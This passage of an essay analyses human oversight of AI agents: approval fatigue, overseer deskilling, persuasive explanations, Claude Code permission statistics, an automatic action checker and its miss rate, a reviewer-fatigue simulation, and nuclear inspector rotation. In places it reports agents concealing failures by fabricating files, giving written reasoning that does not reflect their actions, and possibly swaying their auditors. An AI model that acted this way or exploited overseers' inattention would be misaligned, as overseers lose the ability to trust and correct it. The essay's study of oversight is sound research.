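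The differences here are given as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

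One set of experiments collected by Vaccaro and colleagues used the same design for different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's help 69%. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

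These experiments ended in 2023, and newer AI systems might be easier to work with. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the negative average disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. However, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since updated their analysis in *AutoAnalysis* to cover generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison.

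The update calls for some caution because AI agents searched for the papers, chose which to include and extracted the numbers. The researchers themselves checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability. Individual results also varied very widely in both analyses, so neither average is much use for predicting the result in any particular job.

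These results may not justify removing the overseer once the agent is better than they are. Most of the experiments score performance in ways that suit ordinary tasks, such as the share of answers that are right, but a veto exists mainly to prevent a few serious mistakes. Suppose the overseer in the software company refuses 1 of the 2 harmful requests and wrongly refuses 10 of the 198 harmless ones. They have made the right decision 94.5% of the time, compared with 99% if they had approved everything. Yet they have delayed ten routine jobs and may have saved the customer records, which is probably a good trade.

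The results are more worrying for an overseer who only repeats the agent's work. Someone worse than the agent at reading database commands is unlikely to catch its mistakes by reading the same command. The 2026 update found better results where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though this is only a correlation. For the deletion, the agent could work out which records the command affects, and the overseer could find out whether the legal department still needs them.

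### Whether overseers lose their skill

An overseer may start with enough knowledge and then lose it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation creates this problem for the people who supervise it. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise her argument, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline. The operator still has to step in when something unusual happens, which is when they most need the skills they have stopped practising.

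Medicine provides some direct evidence. During a colonoscopy, doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Some clinics now use AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies performed without this help at four Polish centres. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these colonoscopies (226 of 795) in the three months before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months afterwards.

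The 19 doctors were experienced, and a fall of 6 percentage points could matter a great deal to patients. But nobody assigned patients or doctors at random, so the patients who had an unassisted colonoscopy after AI was introduced may have differed from the earlier ones. The time of year had also changed. The fall persisted after a statistical adjustment, but such an adjustment can correct only for differences that the researchers measured.

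A later Norwegian trial didn't find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients in the first phase, 26.7% with AI, and 27.2% in the last phase. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rate in the last phase was no better or worse than in the first, so the AI seems to have helped them only while they were using it.

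This trial had a preplanned comparison and more patients, so I give it somewhat more weight. But it doesn't rule out a loss of skill. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%. It counted larger polyps, whereas the Polish study counted adenomas, so it might have missed a change in a doctor who had started to overlook small adenomas. The less experienced doctors were also gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden some loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

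Mitchell and colleagues make a much broader claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people need critical judgement, knowledge of the work and a clear picture of what is happening to supervise an agent, and that prolonged use of AI gives them less practice in all three. Developers who supervise coding agents, for example, can become so distant from the code that they struggle to fix simple problems in it. Some people may never acquire these skills because they used an agent from their first day in the job.

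They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives its user a document to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act, so the user has to keep track of a plan already in progress. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt, since agents are changing faster than researchers can study their effects.

The argument that overseers lose their skill by relying on AI is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the claim suggests. Much of it concerns people who hand over their own work to AI, which isn't quite the same as checking somebody else's. One cited study measured brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, which is only distantly related to whether an engineer can recognise a dangerous command. An overseer who reads database commands all day might even get better at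 recognising dangerous ones, though one who never writes such commands may gradually forget what can go wrong with them.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI. They also suggest that overseers record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation, so that they have to form one. The first idea fits the hotline study, in which workers had learned to make decisions without a score. At the software company, this regular practice would take perhaps a day of the overseer's time every fortnight, and managers may not see why they should give up that time while the agents are performing well.

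### When the agent explains itself

The hotline software showed a score without explaining it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing the data behind the score might have helped workers discover the fault. But workers might also have concluded that they no longer needed to open the original records. An AI agent makes this problem harder because it can write an explanation for each request and answer the overseer's questions about it.

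Evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in 2024, but their 2026 update found that AI improved people's performance more when it explained its output. The update measured that improvement against people working alone. If the AI is usually right, an explanation that simply persuades people to agree with it will improve their results, even if it makes them worse at catching its errors.

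Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a possible reason for the disagreement. They reviewed the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that participants usually weren't told the right answers. A typical experiment had a single session of about 30 tasks, with no practice or feedback. When people received explanations without feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When they received both, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.3), although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no benefit. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between them could explain the result.

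If Berger and colleagues are right, a veto has a disadvantage, because refusing an action also prevents anyone from seeing what it would have done. An overseer who stops an agent from deleting some records may never learn whether the deletion was dangerous. If the overseer approves a harmful deletion, they can learn from it, but perhaps not until months later, when a customer asks for their data. The company could partly solve this by running refused commands on a copy of the database and showing the overseer the result.

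The agent may also be better at arguing than the overseer's human colleagues. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change the minds of members of the public about British policy in text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to research them. The debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

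Much of this advantage seems to have come from how much information the AI could supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, but the AI still won by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

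This suggests that a company should keep its agents' explanations short. Even so, the restricted AI was about as persuasive as a coached elite debater, so it could still persuade an overseer to approve the wrong deletion. Knowledge gave people some protection against the AI's advantage over human persuaders, which was 7.0 points among those who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

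These experiments differ from an approval request in two important ways. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade, and the participants discussed political questions that they couldn't settle by looking something up, whereas an overseer can check whether a backup exists. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI system with harmful aims could influence the people who audit it, but none of their four experiments tested people in that role.

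An explanation can also be wrong about the agent itself. Many agents write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, which an overseer could read to look for the agent's reason for deleting the records. But according to Mitchell and colleagues, these accounts are long and dense, and the details are spread across parts of the system that may change or disappear before anyone reads them. They also cite research in which the written reasoning didn't reflect what had driven an agent's actions, so an overseer who reads all of it may still not know why the agent acted. In other work they cite, agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files.

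Training could make this worse, because developers often treat people's approval as a sign that a system has done well. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if tired or poorly informed overseers approve whatever sounds confident, training on those approvals could produce agents whose explanations are easier to approve but no more accurate. This could happen without anyone intending it, because the developers would be rewarding approval when they wanted correct actions.

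One remedy in their paper is to compare an agent's summary of its work with the raw log of what it did. This replaces soft information with something closer to hard information, if the agent can't edit the log. It helps less with the deletion, because the log has no entry for an action the agent hasn't taken yet. To check the deletion beforehand, the overseer would have to count the affected records and find the backup without going through the agent.

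## How the number of requests affects checking

The overseer in the software company needs about 6 minutes per request to count the affected records and find the backup without the agent's help. At that rate, 200 requests take 20 hours. One overseer working an 8-hour day without a break has 2.4 minutes per request. They could check 80 requests properly and approve the other 120 unread, or skim all 200. To have all 200 checked properly in a day, the company would have to pay for the equivalent of two and a half full-time overseers.

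Skimming works badly when the command shows little of what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run a short setup script. The command looks routine and takes two seconds to read, but approving it authorises everything in the script, which the overseer has to open to see.

### When it makes sense to stop checking

Suppose a full check catches a harmful request 80% of the time, and a harmful action that goes ahead costs the company 1,000 minutes of repair work, or about two working days. A check is then worth doing if:

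(share of requests that are harmful) × (chance of catching a harmful one) × (loss) > (cost of the check)

With 2 harmful requests in 200, the left-hand side is 0.01 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 8 minutes. The check takes 6 minutes, so the company should pay for enough overseers to check everything. Suppose it then installs a better agent, which makes only 1 harmful request in 200. A check is now worth 4 minutes but still takes 6. The break-even point is 0.75%, or 3 harmful requests in 400.

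The table gives the daily cost of several policies, in minutes:

| Harmful requests in 200 | Policy | Time spent checking | Harmful actions let through | Loss from them | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Check everything | 1,200 | 0.4 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 1 | Check everything | 1,200 | 0.2 | 200 | 1,400 |
| 1 | Check nothing | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | Check the 50 riskiest | 300 | 0.2 | 200 | 500 |

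If the overseers stop checking when the better agent arrives, the number of harmful actions that get through rises from 0.4 to 1 a day. But the total loss falls from 1,600 to 1,000 minutes, whereas continuing to check everything would reduce it only to 1,400. So if the only choice is between checking everything and checking nothing, an overseer who stops reading the requests is doing what is best for the company.

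This result depends heavily on the size of the loss. A loss of 1,000 minutes may be about right for a broken test database, but it is far too low for customer records that nobody has backed up. If the loss were 10,000 minutes, checking would be worthwhile as long as more than about one request in 1,300 was harmful.

The overseer also does all the checking, while much of the harm from leaked private data falls on customers. An overseer who gave the loss only a tenth of its real weight would stop checking once fewer than 15 of the 200 requests were harmful, so they would skip the checks even with the original agent, when the company would want them done.

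The last row of the table assumes that somebody can pick out 50 requests that always include the harmful one. One overseer can check those in 5 hours, and this policy costs less than any of the others, but it only works if the sorting is reliable.

The formula also assumes a fixed chance of catching a harmful request. With the original agent, checking stops being worthwhile once that chance falls below 60%. It might well fall that far, because people become worse at noticing faults when they watch something predictable or look for something rare.

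### Watching a reliable machine

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They were supposed to notice the malfunctions it missed. The routine's reliability either stayed constant, at a high or low level, or switched between the two levels every 10 minutes.

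After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions the routine had missed if its reliability was constant than if it varied. Parasuraman and colleagues call this complacency. Changes in reliability may have kept people alert. Too much trust in a good machine can't be the whole explanation, since the constant condition included a routine that was consistently poor.

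When monitoring was the participants' only task, they noticed malfunctions very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability changed. This is encouraging for companies that employ dedicated overseers, but the sessions lasted only half an hour, and a dedicated overseer has to stay alert for an eight-hour shift. Developers who answer permission prompts while doing their own work are more like the participants who also had to steer and manage fuel.

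### Looking for something rare

People often miss things that rarely appear, even when looking for them is their only task. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, partly transparent pictures of objects, similar to an X-ray of a suitcase. People were much less accurate when the tool was rare. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, reducing the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% in an artificial baggage-screening task made people four times as likely to miss the target. The share of requests that are harmful in the software company is also 1%.

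In some of these experiments, people get used to answering "nothing there" and do so too quickly. They may then miss a target they would have noticed with another second's thought. People who get a chance to correct their last answer can catch some of these mistakes. If overseers make the same kind of error, a short delay before an approval takes effect might help, but not if the overseer doesn't know what the command does.

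Even trained experts miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested expert radiologists at an urban hospital's breast-screening service. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 known cases, half with cancer, to the normal workload, slowly enough that cancer stayed about as rare as usual. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in a separate session, where half the cases they saw had cancer. The radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in ordinary work than in that session.

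This is strong evidence because the images were the same and the setting was a real clinic. But the radiologists may just have been readier to report a doubtful shadow in the special session, when they knew that cancer was common, rather than better at seeing it. That could also mean more false alarms. An overseer who did the same would refuse more harmless requests along with the harmful ones.

A particular kind of harmful request can also be much rarer than harmful requests overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study in which people played an airport-security game and had to spot 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In the software company, 1% of requests are harmful, but most of those might be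 careless deletions. An attempt to copy private data to a public website might come only once a year, and the overseer would probably be worst at noticing it.

These percentages don't apply directly to AI agents. A dangerous command isn't hidden behind other objects, and an overseer who doubts a command can investigate it, whereas someone searching a picture has only the picture. But an overseer is less likely to have doubts after hundreds of harmless requests in a row.

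A better agent can therefore reduce the value of checking both by making a smaller share of harmful requests and by lowering the overseer's chance of catching one. If the share falls to 0.5% and the chance falls from 80% to 60%, then by the formula a check is worth only 3 minutes.

### Drug alerts in hospitals

Doctors have worked with something like approval requests for decades. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact badly, the hospital's software displays an alert, and the doctor either changes the prescription or overrides the alert. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), a review of pooled results from earlier studies, notes that prescribers override most of these alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a study by Phansalkar and colleagues in which override rates ranged from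 49% to 96% across healthcare systems, with a median of 87%. It also describes research by Ancker and colleagues in which doctors paid less attention to each alert when a patient's visit produced more of them.

An 87% override rate is less alarming than it sounds because many of the alerts don't deserve a response. At one large academic hospital, doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. That leaves about 4 that mattered. A doctor could override the other 44, a rate of 92%, without making a mistake. The danger is that a busy doctor overrides some of the 4 as well. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with more selective rules, which cut the number of alerts by 75%, and more of the staff accepted it.

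Even if those rules removed only insignificant alerts, about 12 would remain per admission, and 8 of those would be unimportant. The overseer in the software company faces a much worse ratio, with 99 harmless requests in every 100.

The way software presents an alert may matter as much as the number of alerts. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a specialist hospital that sorted its alerts into three levels. The hospital's system stopped 97% of the 3,427 prescriptions with a mandatory alert, 54% of the 68,341 with a warning, and 1% of the 52,146 with a reminder.

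The alert levels covered different problems, so the doctors may have had better reasons to change prescriptions that triggered mandatory alerts. Mandatory alerts may also have left them little choice, in which case the 97% reflects how hard the alerts were to bypass rather than how carefully the doctors read them. The hospital reserved the mandatory level for fewer than 3% of its alerts. If it had used that level for all 124,000, it would have blocked much legitimate treatment, and the doctors would probably have demanded a way around it.

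A doctor who overrides a drug alert has already decided to prescribe the drug and knows the patient, so the override may reflect information that the software doesn't have. The overseer didn't choose the agent's action and may have less information about it than the agent has. The hospital figures are therefore better evidence that frequent interruptions make people less attentive than of how often an overseer would approve something harmful.

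### How people use approval requests in Claude Code

Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it reported a figure of 97%. The two figures may cover different periods and groups of users, so they don't prove that people became less careful.

By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered tools such as Python, which can do almost anything. About 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. So for many users, the default veto no longer covered the actions that could do the most damage.

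Anthropic first offered its automated check in March 2026, as an optional mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that the existing default was safe but prevented people from starting a large task and leaving it to run.

The automatic mode lets the agent read files and edit those in the current project without a separate review, because the user can easily inspect and reverse such edits. Actions with more potential for harm go to a second AI model, which first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, then reasons at greater length only about the actions it has flagged. This checker receives the user's requests and the agent's attempted actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed those so that they couldn't lead the checker to a bad decision. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

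In tests before the launch, the checker blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwriting the project's history.

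These 52 cases can't show whether the checker is better than a person. Anthropic collected some of them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, so the sample over-represents dangers that people had noticed. Anthropic wrote that the automatic mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who had been checking every action carefully.

The August 2026 study of paid testers provides a more direct comparison. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic checker's performance stayed the same throughout.

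This is probably the closest available evidence on how the number of requests affects people who oversee AI agents. But testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, for instance by clicking through prompts faster from the start. Even near the start, testers missed about five dangerous commands in six, and fatigue can't explain much of that. They may not have understood the command or may have trusted the agent, and they had little at stake.

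The testers did even worse when compared with the checker command by command. The checker blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the checker let through. If the company had required both to approve, it would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the checker alone, which suggests that an inattentive person adds very little to a good automatic check.

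Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Of the sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, perhaps partly according to how risky the task was, and an AI model graded the harm.

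### Approving each step or intervening later

Experienced Claude Code users auto-approve actions more often than newcomers, but they also interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when needed, and adds that the higher interruption rate may reflect better instincts about when to step in.

The figures fit a change of method reasonably well, but they give little support to the idea that users develop better instincts. Suppose users interrupt only in sessions with automatic approval, and interrupt a quarter of the turns in those sessions regardless of experience. If a fifth of sessions have automatic approval, as among newer users, the overall rate is 5%. If two fifths do, as among experienced users, it is 10%. This is close to the observed rise from 5% to around 9%, even though the calculation assumes that users don't become more watchful.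 The calculation is crude because real users also interrupt when they approve each step. Separate interruption rates for the two kinds of session would help settle the question.

People's reasons for interrupting also vary. Claude classified 500,000 interruptions and attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or correcting the agent. This is useful oversight, though it often concerns the quality of the work more than its safety. In another 7%, users had enough help to continue alone, and in 5% they had changed their minds about what they wanted.

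Anthropic also reports that its own staff went from 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have had less to correct. On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents, people were involved in some form in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, which are the hardest to understand. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that experienced users may bring more of the complex tasks.

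Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. This can mean the user doesn't need to notice every problem. But the agent then decides what the user hears about, and Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments.

The main doubt is still whether people are really watching. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, and a user can easily watch those. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A user who checks email during such a turn has the power to stop the agent but isn't using it. In interviews and a survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* found that how closely software practitioners monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, how much time they have, and how tired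 they are. So limited attention may still be a problem for people who stop approving each step.

Anthropic's interpretation is probably right about some experienced users, especially those who keep their work in a system where they can reverse mistakes. But an interruption may come too late to prevent a deletion that nobody can undo.

### Whether fewer requests would be safer

An overseer with limited attention might stop more harm by receiving fewer requests. Turan explored this with a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026). Software gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold go ahead automatically and the rest go to a human reviewer, so lowering the threshold sends the reviewer more actions.

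Turan used 125 actions that a coding agent might take, deliberately choosing many difficult cases, and labelled 83 of them dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. The simulated reviewer becomes tired. The chance that they catch a danger in request number n is:

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before their judgement starts to decline. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every danger in the first 25 requests. Their chance of catching one then falls by 2 percentage points with each request until it reaches 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

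| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, the safest policy sends the reviewer 80 of the 125 actions. The other 45, some of them dangerous, go ahead without human review. Sending those as well would be less safe, because the reviewer would spend some of their best attention on harmless actions and be tired by the time many of the dangerous ones arrived.

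Fatigue alone isn't enough to produce this peak, although Turan describes the peak as a direct consequence of the assumed fatigue. Even the most tired reviewer in the simulation catches 20% of dangers. If the software chose at random which actions to send, the reviewer would still catch a little more harm on average with each extra request, so sending every action would be safest. Sending fewer is safer only if the software is good at leaving out the harmless ones.

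Suppose the software company's overseer is like Turan's reviewer with a capacity of 25, and the 2 harmful requests can arrive at any time of day. If all 200 requests go to the overseer, they have a 38% chance of catching each harmful one, and 1.24 harmful actions get through on average. If the software instead lets 150 harmless requests run without review and sends only the other 50, the overseer's chance of catching each harmful request rises to 87%, and the average falls to 0.26. If the software wrongly lets one harmful action run and sends the other to the overseer, the average is 1.13, still slightly better than sending everything. But if it picks the 50 requests at random, about 1.6 get through.

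Turan assumed the reviewer's fatigue rather than measuring it, acknowledges this in the paper, and calls for a study that fits the curve to real people. The percentages in the table therefore aren't estimates of how much danger a real overseer would miss. The formula also leaves out rest, so the reviewer in the model doesn't recover after a break or a night's sleep. With breaks, or with two people taking turns, a company might be able to send more requests without losing safety.

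The software would also need a standard for what counts as dangerous, and people may disagree about that. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one labelled 45. Real engineers might agree more or less than this, but a company would still have to decide whose level of caution to use when setting the threshold.

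The simulation and Anthropic's study differ most in how well people do at the start. Turan's reviewer catches everything when fresh, whereas Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. Their later drop to 5% is some evidence for the kind of decline Turan assumed. But if the software company's overseer caught only 17% even when fresh, cutting the requests from 200 to 50 would still let through at least 1.66 of the 2 harmful actions each day, on average. The company would need to improve the checks themselves, for example by showing which records a command affects.

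A small experiment also suggests that cutting the number of requests isn't enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group of 34 had to approve or refuse every action. They blocked 59.6% of the unwanted ones, despite averaging only about 8 seconds per decision. This is far better than Anthropic's testers did, but unwanted actions were common, the descriptions were in plain language, and the session was short.

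Another group had 44 people. For them, an AI model automatically approved 8 harmless actions and sent the other 10 to the participant. Those 10 included all 7 unwanted actions and only 3 others. This group blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, which gives no sign that the shorter list helped. Most people in both groups let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, presumably because the call seemed helpful, though nobody had asked for it. There were only 18 decisions to make, so tiredness was probably not the main problem and a shorter list could do little to help.

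## Working beside the people and systems one oversees

Suppose the software company cuts the overseer's workload to 50 requests a day and gives them their own access to the customer database, so they have the time and information to check properly. An engineer at the next desk wants a deletion approved before Friday's release, but the overseer doubts that the backup works. The engineer covered for the overseer during a family emergency last month, and the engineer's manager writes the overseer's annual review. The overseer may well approve the deletion despite their doubts, and would probably describe it afterwards as a judgement call.

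However, the overseer doubted the backup only because the engineer had complained over lunch that it kept failing. Someone in another building could have refused without awkwardness, but wouldn't have known there was a reason to. So moving overseers further away may prevent capture but also cut them off from the information that made them useful. Other options include changing who pays overseers, who chooses them or how long they stay in one place.

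### Inspectors at nuclear plants

Since 1978 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants, at least two at each. According to the NRC, these resident inspectors visit control rooms, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and hear safety concerns from employees. The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), the manual for this work, calls for an inspector on site every weekday, with gaps of no more than three working days. It also requires at least 50 hours of inspection a year at night, on weekends or on holidays, at times the plant can't easily predict.

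A resident who finds a serious problem tells the plant's operators and the NRC's managers, but other people mostly decide what happens next. The resident's managers oversee the decisions on how serious a finding is and whether to take enforcement action. The NRC can modify, suspend or revoke a plant's licence, but its Office of the Inspector General notes that the power to issue orders belongs to several of the agency's offices and regions. The resident's role is therefore close to advisory, though backed by an agency that can stop the plant from operating. A plant manager has good reason to listen as long as he expects the agency to support the resident. *Supporting the Nuclear Front Line* (Lochbaum, 2015) cites a survey by the agency's inspector general in which only about half of the residents felt they had adequate support.

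Residents usually live near the plant, so the NRC tries to limit their ties to it. It discourages them from attending social events with plant employees and requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with the staff or contractors. It also bans certain NRC employees from owning shares in some nuclear companies. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) reported that 11 employees had admitted breaking this rule, though its completed investigations found no evidence that they had worked on matters involving those companies.

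The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* defines objectivity as freedom from partiality and antagonism, since an inspector who has fallen out with a plant's managers can be biased too. Resident inspectors must spend at least a week each year inspecting another site, so they have something to compare their own plant with. A manager from the regional office should watch each inspector at work once a year and must record the inspector's objectivity in their annual review.

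The inspectors' supervisors also ask plant managers how their dealings with the inspectors are going. This is a sensible way to find an inspector who is rude or unfair, but plant managers are unlikely to complain about one who is too lenient. An inspector who knows about these conversations may also prefer to keep the plant managers happy.

Regulators who work far from any reactor can be lenient too. In late 2001 the NRC let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone an inspection of the nozzles in its reactor lid by about six weeks. When workers inspected the lid, they found that acid had eaten a large hole almost all the way through it. According to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*, the agency's inspector general concluded that staff had allowed the delay largely because they worried about the cost to the plant's owner. The NRC's chairman sharply criticised the inspector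 general's report.

A more recent case involved tests of powerful electrical faults that can cause explosions and fires at nuclear plants. At a private meeting in August 2019, people from the nuclear industry asked the NRC to halt the tests, and a manager stopped the tests the same day. The agency had already spent about $437,000 on experiments that it could no longer use. The manager agreed with the industry that the test procedures were inadequate, which may have been an honest technical judgement. But the NRC later ran the tests under essentially the same procedures, at an extra cost of about $377,000. Rotating the resident inspectors at every plant would not have changed either of these decisions.

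### How long an inspector should stay

The NRC also limits how many years a resident inspector can spend at one plant. The limit was five years in 1997, when the NRC (1997) wrote that it appeared to have helped inspectors remain objective. It later became seven years, and in September 2025 the Commission raised it to ten. Safford (2025), in *Staff Requirements*, attributed the latest change to "continued difficulty in staffing" these posts. Commissioner Christopher Hanson (2025) also argued, in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, that forcing inspectors to move at least every seven years made the posts harder to fill.

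None of this shows that inspectors stay objective for ten years. The Commission told its staff to assess the change later, but only for its effect on recruitment and retention. The staff could therefore judge the longer limit a success even if inspectors had become more lenient.

The NRC's self-assessment for 2025 found seven resident offices less than 90% staffed, although this was better than in earlier years. A slightly too friendly inspector is probably still safer than a vacancy, which leaves nobody to catch problems.

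Rotation also loses local knowledge. Suppose a new resident needs 18 months to learn a plant's weak points. They would spend 30% of their time there as a beginner under a five-year limit, or 15% under a ten-year limit. Even so, the plant's own engineers may have worked there for 25 years.

Some of this loss is avoidable. A plant with two residents can stagger their departures so that one always knows the site. The NRC lets a successor start up to 12 months before the previous inspector's tour ends, and NRC's *Senior Resident and Resident Inspector Site Turnover* (2019) sets out how to hand over the job. At nuclear fuel sites, the NRC (2026) aims for about three months of overlap. In a good handover, the new inspector learns which pump keeps failing, but may also pick up the old inspector's belief that the maintenance manager can be trusted, which is one of the things rotation is meant to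 remove.

The agency has also changed its policy on inspectors returning to a plant. In 2024 it allowed repeat tours at the same plant, even without a period elsewhere. Somebody then complained about an inspector who had worked at one plant, spent several years as an NRC engineer, and then moved to a neighbouring plant run by the same company. The inspector general found that the posting broke no rule but that the agency's guidance on objectivity was inconsistent. Under the manual that took effect in July 2026, inspectors normally can't return to a plant. A regional administrator can make an exception only after an inspector has spent at least four years on other assignments.

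The best data on familiarity come from factory audits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyses nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international companies. Auditors look for problems such as unsafe buildings, child labour and unpaid overtime. Audit teams reported fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before. They also reported fewer when the factory paid for the audit or when the team had less training or experience.

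Returning auditors may become lenient, but there are other possible explanations. A factory may really have improved, perhaps because the same auditor explained the problems clearly the first time. A returning auditor may also stop writing up small faults that the managers have promised to fix. The researchers tried to account for differences between factories, but nobody assigned the auditors at random, so the study can't fully rule out these explanations.

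The result about experience also complicates the case for rotation. If a company replaces a familiar expert with an unfamiliar beginner, it may gain independence but lose skill, and end up with no more reported violations. Sending an experienced auditor from another site avoids this, but it costs more in travel and leaves the other site without its expert. The NRC's rule of one week a year elsewhere is a cheap compromise, but the NRC gave itself a red rating on that measure for 2025, which it blamed on the government shutdown.

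### Fewer inspections by the same people

In March 2026 the NRC announced changes that would cut standard inspection hours at plants by an estimated 38%. Each plant keeps both resident inspectors, but they have less to inspect. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the agency dropped five of the residents' inspection procedures and moved their most important parts into other procedures. In 2025 the agency had already told inspectors to examine only the minimum number of samples for each procedure.

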